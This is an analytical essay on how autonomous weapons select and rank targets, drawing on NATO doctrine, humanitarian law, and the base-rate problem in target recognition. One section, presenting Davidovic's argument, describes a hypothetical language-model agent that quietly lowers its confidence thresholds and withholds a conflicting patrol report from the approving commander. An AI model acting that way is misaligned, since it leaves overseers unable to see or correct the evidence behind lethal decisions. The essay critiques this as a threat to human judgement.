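# How autonomous weapons should choose and rank targets, and when they should hold fire

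## What autonomous weapons are and how armed forces choose targets

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980. It searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, tracks them and fires without input from its operator. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Armed forces have so far kept autonomous weapons mainly for targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects better sensors and machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and surroundings. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons,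 a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, and were still revising their working definition in June 2026.

In a hypothetical case, an area holds 10 enemy rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian lorries. The launchers are mounted on trucks and look much like the lorries. A commander sends out a weapon to find and destroy the launchers. Nobody knows where any of them are, so something other than the commander has to determine which vehicles the weapon hits.

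### Who picks the particular vehicle

The commander could also attack the launchers with a remotely operated weapon, which a person controls from a distance. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, sits in a ground station, watches video from the aircraft and decides when to release a missile. A member of the crew still looks at a particular vehicle and chooses it as the target.

Other weapons fly on their own to a preselected target, a person or object that a human chose before release. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a bomb that steers itself to coordinates fixed in advance, and it cannot detect whether a target such as a launcher is still there. The HARM, an anti-radiation missile, homes in on the signals of an enemy radar that the crew has already identified. It can refine its point of impact, but it does not compare one radar with another.

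The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, also homes in on radar signals, and it is an autonomous weapon system. Its operators launch it into a defined area without naming a particular radar. The Harpy circles, compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on one that matches without further human confirmation. That library is an example of a target profile, the stored description against which a system compares what its sensors detect. A HARM and a Harpy may destroy the same radar in much the same physical way, but they differ in what their operators knew and chose at launch. Sari points out that if a crew widens a homing missile's release settings until it may strike any member of a class within a search area, the missile begins to select targets.

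The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) draws the same distinction. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An order to destroy the three launchers now parked at a crossroads therefore leads to a semi-autonomous attack, while an order to destroy any launchers in the area leads to an autonomous one. The second attack is still autonomous if a person watches the weapon and can stop it, because the weapon needs no further human input to continue.

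Decision-support systems are software that recommends or ranks targets for people but applies no force itself. Project Maven, a US programme, runs computer vision over video and satellite imagery and marks objects for analysts to examine. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data before it generates an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a lorry for a launcher can hit it at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. They add that the distinction can blur in practice. A person who approves every recommendation without looking does little to prevent such mistakes.

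Blanchard and Bruun note that some people class mines as autonomous weapons because a mine goes off without further human intervention. Sari excludes them because a mine typically applies no criteria and makes no comparison. His view better fits the ordinary meaning of "select", and the American directive does not cover mines either.

### How NATO narrows its list of candidates

Armed forces with time to plan choose targets in stages. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase cycle in which staff gather possible targets and then discard most of them. It describes how staff should work, which is not always how they work in a war, and member states attach reservations to it. It is still the clearest public account of what "selecting a target" involves.

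The cycle starts with guidance. NATO's political council approves target sets, which are broad groups of related things the force may attack, and the commander of the joint task force turns them into objectives and detailed instructions. The instructions include how crews must identify a target and which targets need approval from higher up. In the invented case, the council approves rocket artillery. This excludes bridges, barracks and power stations before anyone has looked at the ground, and the commander must ask the council to add any of them.

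In the next step, discovery, analysts locate and identify things of interest. They then build a file on each, a step called target development. At the basic level, the file has to establish what the thing is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. At the intermediate level, analysts assess how losing it would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. Many candidates are ruled out at this stage, for example because a vehicle's suspicious load turns out to be drainpipes.

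Quality control checks whether the evidence in the file is reliable. Intelligence staff at least one command level above the task force coordinate this accuracy check, with help from outside specialists. A file that relies on one old photograph may fail even if its conclusion is true.

The remaining targets go on a candidate list for validation, normally by a board that the commander chairs with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives, whether the object is a lawful target, and whether the rules of engagement allow the attack. Validated targets go on the joint target list. Those that forces may attack only under special conditions, such as not before a certain date, go on a restricted list. Protected objects such as hospitals go on a no-strike list.

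Validation alone does not authorise an attack. Staff work out which weapon could achieve the desired effect, estimate the harm to civilians, and rank the targets by the commander's priorities. The commander then approves the resulting joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to subordinate forces. Just before the attack, the crew must still make a positive identification by confirming that the object in view is the approved target. NATO's check covers both function and location, so the right kind of vehicle in the wrong place fails it.

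The numbers below are made up, but they show how the filters act on the ten launchers and the thousand lorries.

| Stage | What drops out | Launchers left | Lorries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Everything outside the approved target sets; nobody has yet examined a vehicle | 10 | 1,000 |
| Discovery | Vehicles that look ordinary, and one launcher hidden in a barn | 9 | 21 |
| Development | Lorries that analysts see making deliveries | 9 | 7 |
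| Quality control | Files that rest on a single weak source | 8 | 2 |
| Validation | A lorry with no evidence of military use; a launcher beside a waterworks, moved to the restricted list | 7 | 1 |
| Ranking and approval | Low-priority launchers, because the force has weapons for only six targets | 5 | 1 |
| Positive identification | The last lorry, and a launcher that has driven away | 4 | 0 |

The force destroys four launchers and no lorries. Six launchers survive, only one of them because of a legal or policy restriction. The filters remove real targets as well as false ones, for reasons such as poor evidence, political caution and a shortage of missiles. One lorry passed every office check and reached the commander's approved list, and only the crew's final check prevented an attack on it.

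### When a target appears without warning

Suppose the launcher in the barn drives out at dawn and prepares to fire. There is no file on it, and the board will not meet in time. NATO handles such cases through dynamic targeting rather than the deliberate targeting described above. Dynamic targeting applies to targets that staff knew about but could not locate, targets they had identified but did not select, and targets nobody expected. It usually covers the current 24 hours.

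The sequence runs find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Someone detects the vehicle (find), establishes what and where it is (fix), and keeps it in view (track). Staff then choose a weapon, check restrictions and obtain approval (target). Forces attack (engage), collect information (exploit) and assess the results (assess). The first four steps still include discovery, development, validation and approval, but in compressed form. NATO expects staff to develop, validate and rank unexpected targets too, and allows them to divert forces already in the field to strike them.

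Acting quickly leaves less time to gather evidence. According to US joint doctrine of 2018, which Sari cites, staff might not describe such targets in the same detail before an attack. It is also hard to get a second opinion from a higher headquarters while a launcher is preparing to fire. Commanders can prepare in part by placing a target "on call", which means that staff have planned the strike in full except for its time and place. Still, the launcher at dawn will usually get fewer and hastier checks than the ones in the table, as would a lorry mistaken for it.

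### Three legal rules and the orders that add to them

Legal tests apply to both kinds of targeting. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Many of its rules on attacks also bind states as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature. A lorry ordinarily does not, but it can qualify through its use, for example if it carries rockets to the launchers. NATO tells its staff to presume, where there is doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation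 to that instruction, denying that customary law contains such a presumption, so two allies in doubt about the same lorry could begin with different assumptions.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison uses what the attacker expects beforehand, so unforeseeable harm does not make an attack unlawful, and a reckless attack is not excused because civilians happened to escape harm. The test applies only to attacks on military objectives. An attack aimed at a civilian lorry violates the rule of distinction, however small the harm.

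Precautions are duties of care in planning and carrying out an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers disagree about when attackers must verify the target if a weapon finds its own targets.

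Rules of engagement are orders in which political and military authorities set out when forces may use force in a given operation. They may be stricter than the law of armed conflict for reasons of policy, and NATO states that its targeting guidance may never be looser. For example, the law might well permit an attack on the launcher beside the waterworks, but an order might forbid it because the alliance wants the town to have water after the war. A commander who ignored the order would breach discipline without necessarily breaking the law.

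A strike that follows orders can still be unlawful. NATO's council authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation, and some nations use a numerical limit on expected civilian casualties. The commander must still decide, for each target, whether harm within those limits would be excessive. For example, a strike expected to kill three civilians may fall under the limit but be unlawful if the target is a broken-down launcher that the enemy has already abandoned.

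### Which of the choices pass to the machine

A machine could in principle take over any step of the cycle, but according to Sari, the software now in use handles single tasks and no existing system runs the whole sequence. Quality control is among the harder steps to automate, because judging whether a source is reliable depends on context that is difficult to capture in formal rules. Automation is harder still on a weapon in flight, which has less computing power than a headquarters and less access to intelligence. People most often cite the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, as a counterexample. A United Nations panel reported its use against retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Even if the report is accurate, it does not show that the drone developed or validated targets on board. Sari's judgement that full automation is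 unrealistic in a deployed weapon rests on present hardware, however, and is the part of his argument most likely to become outdated.

A bomb sent to fixed coordinates is at the opposite extreme, because people have made every choice before release. The hard cases lie between these extremes, and the launcher mission is one of them. People choose the type of target, the area and the profile. The weapon detects vehicles, compares each with the profile and, if several match, may have to rank them. A match then serves as validation, approval and positive identification at once, and the weapon attacks. Sari observes that these tasks are much more like the compressed sequence of dynamic targeting than the deliberate one.

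The commander selected a type of target, rocket launchers, and the weapon selected this particular vehicle, so the question "who selected the target?" has no good single answer here. It is more useful to ask who, or what, now performs each stage of targeting.

It is not obvious who would do some of these checks for an autonomous weapon. In the table, officers read a file on each vehicle, a lawyer could ask what evidence showed that a given lorry was military, and somebody noticed the waterworks. Before an autonomous launch there are no files on particular vehicles, because nobody knows which ones the weapon will find. Staff can do some checks in advance for the whole area, for instance by excluding a zone around the waterworks, and engineers can build versions of some checks into the weapon. Any check that neither group has covered will not happen. Whether the weapon attacked the lorry that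 stayed on the target list until the crew's last look would then depend on how well its target profile distinguishes a load of pipes from a rack of rockets.

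## What people decide before the system is launched

Before an autonomous weapon is launched, people decide what it may attack, where and for how long, how certain it must be, which targets come first and when it must break off. These instructions form its mandate. In the launcher mission, the mandate has to replace the target files and the reviews by the validation board and lawyers, since none of these will cover the particular vehicles.

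In the hypothetical case, the search area is a square, ten kilometres on each side. Farmland covers the western half, and the eastern half has a town, a main road and the waterworks. The 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries are somewhere inside. The system flies for up to two hours and can attack up to four vehicles. Weapon designers have long considered searches of this size. Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) describes LOCAAS, a planned munition that would search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) and identify targets there.

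The commander must also decide whether to send an autonomous weapon at all. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, argues that the duty of precautions may require a different weapon if one is feasible and would reduce civilian harm, for example because a person could stop the strike. The commander therefore needs a reason not to use a remotely operated aircraft, whose crew could look at each vehicle. One reason could be that enemy jamming would cut the crew's radio link.

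### The parts of a mandate

The entries below are one way to fill in a mandate for the launcher mission.

| Part | What people might fix | What this leaves to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Truck-mounted rocket launchers only | Whether a given vehicle is one |
| Target profile | Shape, size and heat pattern of the enemy's launchers | How well a muddy or half-hidden vehicle fits |
| Area | The square, minus a zone around the waterworks | Where to search within it |
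| Duration | Two hours from launch | The moment of each attack |
| Number of attacks | Four at most | Which vehicles use up the four |
| Certainty threshold | 95 per cent | The estimate for each vehicle |
| Priorities | Launchers preparing to fire come before parked ones | Which launchers are preparing to fire |
| Conditions for aborting | People near the vehicle; loss of track | Whether either condition has arisen |

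Some of these instructions limit the system much more tightly than others. A boundary on a map is easy to follow as long as the navigation works. "Preparing to fire" is harder, because the system has to rely on a visible sign such as a raised rack, and a tipper lorry with its bed raised can look similar.

Choosing a target type and choosing a target profile are separate decisions. The type is a category that a commander and a lawyer both understand, such as "rocket launcher". The profile is a set of measurements that stands in for that category. These measurements may miss a launcher under a tarpaulin, and they will still fit one that friendly troops captured yesterday.

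Engineers may build the target profile years before the war, while staff draw the area on the day of the attack. The ICRC still expects the user to understand the sensors, how the profile is defined, and how weather, darkness or enemy deception might affect both. In its view, a user who activates a system without knowing what else could trigger a strike carries out an indiscriminate attack, meaning one liable to hit military and civilian things without distinction. A commander who picks "launcher, truck-mounted" from a menu is therefore responsible for a definition that somebody else wrote.

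Armed forces already settle some of these matters before they detect a target. NATO's target selection standards, as Sari explains, prescribe how accurate and how recent detection data must be. They cover location error, the minimum size of an object, and the distinction between moving and stationary objects.

A mandate can let the weapon choose its means of attack as well as its target. LOCAAS was to carry a warhead with three settings for different kinds of target. The munition itself would choose the setting, which affects the danger to anyone nearby.

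Abort conditions are the part of the mandate that can deal with unexpected circumstances. Some are narrow. A Harpy, for instance, breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting. Sari considers a much wider condition, under which a system would disengage whenever it detected a risk to civilians or their property, so that it never had to judge whether the harm was excessive. He expects this to limit the weapon's usefulness severely. In the launcher mission, the system would have to spare a launcher parked beside a farmhouse, and probably one parked beside an ordinary lorry. The condition protects only the people and buildings that the sensors can detect.

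### The Harpy and a weapon with a broader mandate

To compare what different weapons leave to the machine, Sari divides verification into four tasks. A person or a machine must gather information about a possible target, assess how reliable the information is, classify the target under the law, and confirm that the target about to be hit is the one that passed these tests.

People complete the legal classification before launching a Harpy. They decide that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble the library of signatures and set how certain a match must be. The weapon does all or part of the other three tasks as it matches signals to that library. Sari gives two reasons why the weapon's share of the work is modest. The signal the Harpy detects is the same feature that puts the radar in the permitted category, so a match needs no further judgement about what the object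 is. The weapon also strikes as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to keep track of one target among others for long.

The Harpy attacks only radars, but it can still have wide freedom over where and when it strikes. Sari cites a report that it can search for two and a half hours. A radar signal also carries no information about who is standing next to the antenna.

He models his other weapon, which is hypothetical, on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that uses machine learning to recognise targets through its electro-optical sensor. In the standard use that Rafael described in 2019, a pilot selects the type of target and assigns each munition a particular target to look for. Rafael left users to decide, through their policy and rules of engagement, whether the munition may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company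 mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. A change of policy or software could therefore turn a weapon for preselected targets into one that selects its own, with little visible difference in the munition.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument, introduces the Harpy and the SPICE-250 as fielded systems but omits the pilot's allocation of targets. Sari's longer paper is the better guide on this point. The Harpy selects its own targets in ordinary use, but the broader argument needs an added assumption about how people would use the SPICE-250.

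Under that assumption, people send the weapon into an area to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions nobody knows. They approve the classes of target, build the target profiles, set the certainty threshold and write the criteria for ranking targets. The system classifies each vehicle it detects, ranks the ones that qualify, divides its attack among them, tracks its chosen target and confirms that it matches a profile before striking.

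Sari finds that the machine now does more of the verification, for three reasons. First, it recognises vehicles by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so the result depends on how well a vehicle's appearance indicates its military character. Second, time passes between detection and attack, so the system must check that it is still following the same vehicle. Third, if the system adjusted its own profiles or thresholds as it learned, it would begin to alter the legal classification that people had made. The learning Rafael describes happens before the strike, which gives people a chance to test the result. The ICRC is most worried about learning that continues after activation, because the user could then no longer foresee what would trigger an attack. It considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

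The launcher mission is closer to this hypothetical weapon than to the Harpy, even though it has only one target type. A parked launcher emits nothing comparable to a hostile radar signal, so the system must identify it by appearance. The commander could make the mission more like the Harpy's by permitting attacks only on vehicles that the system has seen fire a rocket. Few lorries would then be at risk of being mistaken for launchers, but every launcher would fire at least one rocket before the system could attack it.

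### From choosing vehicles to choosing what to attack

Armed forces have gradually handed functions to machines. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, lists acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, ranking them by priority, and timing the shot (CNAS, 2021). The US military eventually fielded systems that could perform all the functions of an engagement autonomously, but a person normally defines the kind of target that such systems may attack.

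The more broadly a commander words an order, the more the system has to decide. "Destroy the launchers in this square" leaves it to choose which vehicles to attack. "Destroy artillery and air defences in the province" also leaves it to choose between kinds of target, across an area where nobody has counted the civilian traffic. "Stop rockets from reaching the city" names no kind of target, so the system would have to work out that a lorry carrying rockets counts, and then decide whether to attack the fuel depot, the bridge that the launchers cross or the power station that supplies the rocket factory.

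A person can inspect a profile of one launcher and ask what else resembles it, but can't do this for a list of target types that the system has yet to draw up. Broader orders leave fewer particular decisions to examine before launch, so the review has to rely more on general confidence in the system.

*The Strategic Robot Problem* (Roff, 2014) addresses the far end of this scale. It examines how armed forces generate target lists, whereas much of the debate at the time was about whether robots could spare non-combatants. Roff argues that making such a list is inherently strategic, and that handing the task to a machine would undermine the structures of command and control and leave human beings with no real role.

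NATO's rule that its political council must approve target sets helps show why making a target list is a political decision. An alliance that attacks rocket launchers is trying to stop the rockets. If it adds power stations, it puts pressure on a whole society and may widen the war or make a settlement harder. Even if every target on the machine's list were lawful, the list could still commit a government to a war it did not intend to fight. Better recognition of civilians would therefore not answer Roff's objection.

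The objection is much weaker against the Harpy or the launcher mission, where people name the type of target. Sari thinks automating the whole cycle in a deployed weapon is unrealistic for now, so the kind of weapon Roff feared is not the immediate problem. Political leaders could also approve the target sets and let a machine fill in the list, which would leave the largest choices to people, though not all the strategic ones. For example, the order in which a force attacks an enemy's radars can reveal where it plans to send its aircraft. A headquarters computer could also compile the list long before anyone launches a weapon.

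### When software shapes the mandate

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that agentic AI can displace human judgement at this earlier stage, while commanders are still learning what is on the battlefield. She is concerned with agents built on large language models, the software behind chatbots. A person gives such an agent a goal in plain language. The agent then plans steps towards it, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and continues until it classifies the goal as complete. Militaries want these agents for data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources into one picture.

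She identifies four features that make the agents useful but, she argues, also shift judgement away from people. They take initiative, for example by sending another drone to look when a picture is unclear. They interpret conflicting or ambiguous material. They break a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorder these as the situation changes. They also remember earlier observations, which can change how they treat new ones. An agent that remembers how tree shade once altered the apparent colour of a vehicle might accept lower confidence the next time, without asking anyone.

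Suppose the commander types, "Find the launchers that have been firing on the town." The agent gathers radar tracks, drone video and intercepted messages. It discounts a patrol report that conflicts with the video, concludes that the launchers are in the square and proposes a mandate with an area, a profile and a two-hour window. The commander reads and approves the proposal. Formally, a human set every part of the mandate, but the commander never saw the patrol report, which might have led to a different area.

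Davidovic's minimum standard for human involvement is that human judgement must help explain why one target was hit and not another. A step that is merely required, such as a signature, does not meet this standard. Data fusion largely determines which targets the approving officer sees and how they look. If agents do the fusion, she concludes, the officer's judgement explains too little of the outcome.

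Critics may object that people exercised judgement when they designed and tested the agent. She replies that the agent's goals and memory change, which takes the result too far from anything the developers or the commander intended. Real-time monitoring would be a better safeguard, but she doubts that people could follow so many decisions without another AI system to interpret them. She leaves open whether supervision through such a system would be enough.

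Davidovic answers the objection that a person still makes the final decision with an example. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. If the prosecutor charges the innocent man, it is mainly because of what the officer passed on.

The analogy shows that a decision can lose much of its value when the evidence behind it is selective. But the officer in her story is human, and commanders have always relied on analysts who leave things out, so it does not show that the problem is peculiar to machines. Her stronger argument is that an analyst can usually explain an omission and be held responsible for it, whereas a language model's interpretation is opaque and may vary from one run to the next. Much then depends on whether staff can still get the discarded material and have time to look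 at it. NATO's quality control exists for this purpose, but staff who use an agent to save time will be under pressure to skip it.

Davidovic's argument is conceptual, and she reports no test of officers working with such agents. Lattice, a command platform from the American company Anduril, already merges data from many sensors, but she knows of no public evidence that a language model runs it. She does point to clear plans. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its Defense Innovation Unit then offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

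Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic. She recommends new methods of testing and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also wants some controls that no language model interprets. In the launcher mission, a fixed boundary in the weapon's navigation software would be one such control, but an instruction to an agent to "stay well clear of the town" would not.

### What limits on place, time and target type achieve

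Limits allow people to check a mandate. The commander cannot know which vehicles the system will attack, so the ICRC says that users must assess in advance every strike that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any time while the system is active. It argues that only strict limits reduce the possibilities to a number that people can assess. Sari disputes that people can complete verification before launch, but even on his account, tight limits would leave the machine less to verify.

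Reducing the area helps most when it excludes a larger share of the civilians than of the targets. Suppose the eastern half of the square holds 800 lorries and 3 launchers, and the western half 200 lorries and 7 launchers. Confining the system to the west puts four fifths of the lorries out of reach and reduces the number of lorries per launcher from 100 to about 29. If lorries and launchers were each divided evenly between the two halves, the same restriction would halve the number of lorries at risk but leave 100 per launcher, so any single attack would be as likely as before to hit a lorry. The commander does not know how the launchers are distributed, but can often find out where civilian traffic is heavy.

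The length of the mission matters because traffic moves. If 60 lorries enter the square each hour and 60 leave, the system could encounter 1,120 different lorries in two hours and 1,720 in twelve. Each additional lorry is another chance for a false match. On a shorter mission, the staff's information about the area also has less time to go out of date, but the system has less time to find launchers.

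A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage a system can do. If the cap is four, the system can make at most four wrong choices, however badly its target profile works. The cap doesn't make any one choice more accurate.

Limits on target type address a different risk, that an object's legal status may change between launch and attack. A lorry that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective only while that use lasts. For this reason the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are also usually easier to recognise. The ICRC notes that a profile based on the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to fit a merchant ship, while one for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily fit the trucks of fleeing civilians. Rocket launchers are military by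 nature, but the ones in the square look like lorries. Restricting the system to launchers therefore settles the question of legal status, but the system could still mistake a lorry for a launcher.

The system can stay within all these limits and still fail to protect civilians who arrive after launch. Suppose an hour into the mission, shelling closes a road further south, and families in lorries turn into the western half of the square. The system is still inside its area, the two hours have not run out, and it may still attack only launchers. But staff chose the western half because it was nearly empty, and now there are civilians in it. The ICRC warns that such changes become more likely as the area and duration grow, especially in or near towns.

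Physical barriers can keep people away from a stationary weapon, but they are little use around fifty square kilometres of farmland. A person monitoring the mission could respond to the new traffic by deactivating the system, unless jamming cut the link. For systems that allow no such intervention, the ICRC calls for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it when it no longer serves its purpose. A timer that did this would prevent an attack on the third day, but not one in the second hour. The commander could also have the system abort if the assumption used to choose the area appears wrong, for example if it counts more than 300 vehicles in the west. This might prevent an attack on the convoy, but it would not protect a family in a single lorry.

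Experience with landmines gives some reason for caution. A 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long certain mines could stay active. A year later, a large majority of states decided these measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them. The comparison is imperfect, because an old mine may lie in the ground for years and go off under anyone, whereas the launcher system flies for two hours and compares what it detects with a profile. But using either weapon depends on a judgement about who will be there later.

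According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today avoid the difficulty because armed forces keep them away from civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor. The ICRC wants a treaty that allows autonomous weapons to be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The launcher mission would not meet that condition, because there are 1,000 lorries in the square. Even under existing law, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A commander who wanted to go ahead would need good evidence that the system can tell a launcher from a lorry.

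## Recognising a lawful target with limited sensors

Sensors measure light, heat, radar echoes, sound or radio signals, and software has to turn those measurements into a label such as "launcher". With a camera, the software first marks the parts of the image that might contain a vehicle. It then calculates features of each part, such as its outline, proportions and pattern of warm and cool surfaces, and compares them with the target profile. If the match scores high enough, the software labels the vehicle a launcher and tracks it until the strike.

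Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, gives a similar account of current drones in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 survey of expert opinion by the news agency UNN. A drone's computer compares the camera image with examples that people loaded beforehand, then steers the drone towards the match. He adds that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator would.

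The ICRC lists four points at which an attack based on a target profile can go wrong. The profile may not fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor may measure badly, the software may misinterpret a good measurement, or the weapon may miss the object it correctly identified. Accuracy tests can easily fail to reveal a bad profile, because a system can match its profile perfectly and still attack the wrong kind of thing.

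### Features that define a target and features that accompany it

A Harpy identifies its targets by their radar emissions, but anti-radiation missiles can also home in on civilian radar stations.

The launcher mission involves more guesswork. The camera records a row of dark circles behind a lorry's cab. The software treats the circles as launch tubes, the tubes as a sign of a launcher, and the launcher as an enemy weapon worth attacking. But the circles could be the ends of drainpipes, or the launcher could be a burnt-out wreck whose destruction would bring no military advantage.

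Sari calls such features proxies, meaning things a sensor can measure that tend to accompany the legal category but are not part of its definition. Sari also points out that a lawyer who confirms that rocket launchers are military objectives has not established whether the object the sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The duty of verification applies to that object.

In machine learning, the proxies come out of training. Engineers supply labelled pictures, and training adjusts the software until its labels match theirs. The software may rely on any feature that separates, say, pictures of launchers from pictures of lorries. If most of the launchers were photographed in muddy fields and most of the lorries on dry roads, mud could count as evidence of a launcher. The system would then do well on other pictures from the same collection but badly after a dry month, when the fields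 are no longer muddy.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona measured a similar effect in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), using photographs of animals from twenty fixed wildlife cameras. The software recognised animals very well at the locations where it had trained, but did poorly at new ones, where the same kinds of animals appeared against different backgrounds. Recognition software has improved since 2018, and the study did not involve vehicles, so its error rates do not carry over to a weapon. The study does show why recognition software has to be tested in places where it was not trained.

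An enemy can also exploit a proxy. A wooden frame with the right outline may draw an attack, and a tarpaulin over a real target may prevent one. Radar crews can hide from a Harpy by switching off their radar, but then they can't use it. A launcher crew gives up much less by covering its tubes.

### Why most reports can be wrong when targets are rare

Suppose the system detects 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly reports 2 per cent of harmless vehicles as launchers (its false alarm rate). In an area with 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, it would report 9 launchers and 20 lorries, so only 9 of its 29 reports, or 31 per cent, would be right.

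The general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, is

share of reports that are right = (d × T) / (d × T + f × C),

where d is the detection rate, T the number of targets, f the false alarm rate and C the number of harmless objects. The low result comes from the hundred lorries for every launcher. Statisticians call the share of real targets among all the objects the base rate, and people often forget it when they judge a test by its accuracy alone.

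The table applies the formula to variations on the mission. Fractions of a vehicle are averages over many missions.

| Situation | Launchers reported | Lorries reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the whole square | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Same, but the system detects every launcher | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Same, but fog raises the false alarm rate to 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| One look at the western half only (7 launchers, 200 lorries) | 6.3 | 4 | 61% |
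| Two independent looks at the whole square | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Two looks, but half of the false alarms come from pipes that fool both | 8.1 | 10.2 | 44% |
| Two looks that make identical errors | 9 | 20 | 31% |

Even if the system detected every real target, its reports would be only slightly more reliable. For 95 per cent of its reports to be right after a single look, it could mistake only about one lorry in 2,100 for a target. Under the mandate for this mission it may make four attacks. If it attacked the first four vehicles it reported after one look, it would hit nearly three lorries on average.

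A manufacturer could truthfully make the same system sound much more accurate. In a test with 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it would detect 90 of the launchers and mistake 2 lorries for launchers, so 98 per cent of its reports would be right. That percentage depends on the mix of objects, even when the software is the same. A buyer therefore needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of how many harmless objects the system will meet in the area.

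The phrase "false alarm rate" can mislead because it has two meanings. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) gives a rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network that detects drones by their sound. If 1.6 per cent of its alarms are false, an alarm is almost always right. If 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set it off, the reliability of an alarm depends on how many harmless sounds there are. In the lorry example, a rate of 1.6 per cent in the second sense would produce 16 false reports and 9 true ones. That may be tolerable for an alarm that only tells people to look up, but a weapon that attacked on every report would hit lorries more often than launchers.

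### When a second look helps

A second look removes most false alarms only if its errors are independent of the first look's. In that case, an average of 0.4 of the 20 lorries (2 per cent) would be mistaken for launchers again. The second look also misses a tenth of the 9 launchers.

Two video frames taken a second apart provide almost the same evidence, as do ten drones that run the same software and view a lorry from the same side. If one drone misidentifies the lorry because of its load of pipes, the others probably will too, so their agreement adds little. A view from another angle helps somewhat more. A different kind of evidence, such as an intercepted message or a record of the vehicle leaving an artillery base, may help a great deal because the pipes do not affect it. Sari cites a Danish military manual that calls for several types of information, preferably independent ones, before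 an attack. Staff at a headquarters can often meet that standard, but a small weapon in flight may have only its camera.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path. The software's criteria were broad, covering such missiles from around the world and not only those Iraq might have had. As a second check, the battery sent a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but received no reply. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a fault in the Tornado's equipment. A missile would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply did little to distinguish the aircraft from one.

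Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified only one flight in a thousand, it would have reported 41 friendly aircraft as missiles, along with the nine real ones. Crews had little time to question a report and had learned to trust the software. These cases are more than twenty years old and are weak evidence of how accurate present systems are, but a low error rate can still produce more false targets than real ones when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles.

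### What the evidence from Ukraine measures

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers for a report summarised by The Decoder. According to CSIS, software that steers a small attack drone on its final approach raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones per target are often enough, instead of eight or nine. The software helps because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link or a highly skilled pilot during that phase.

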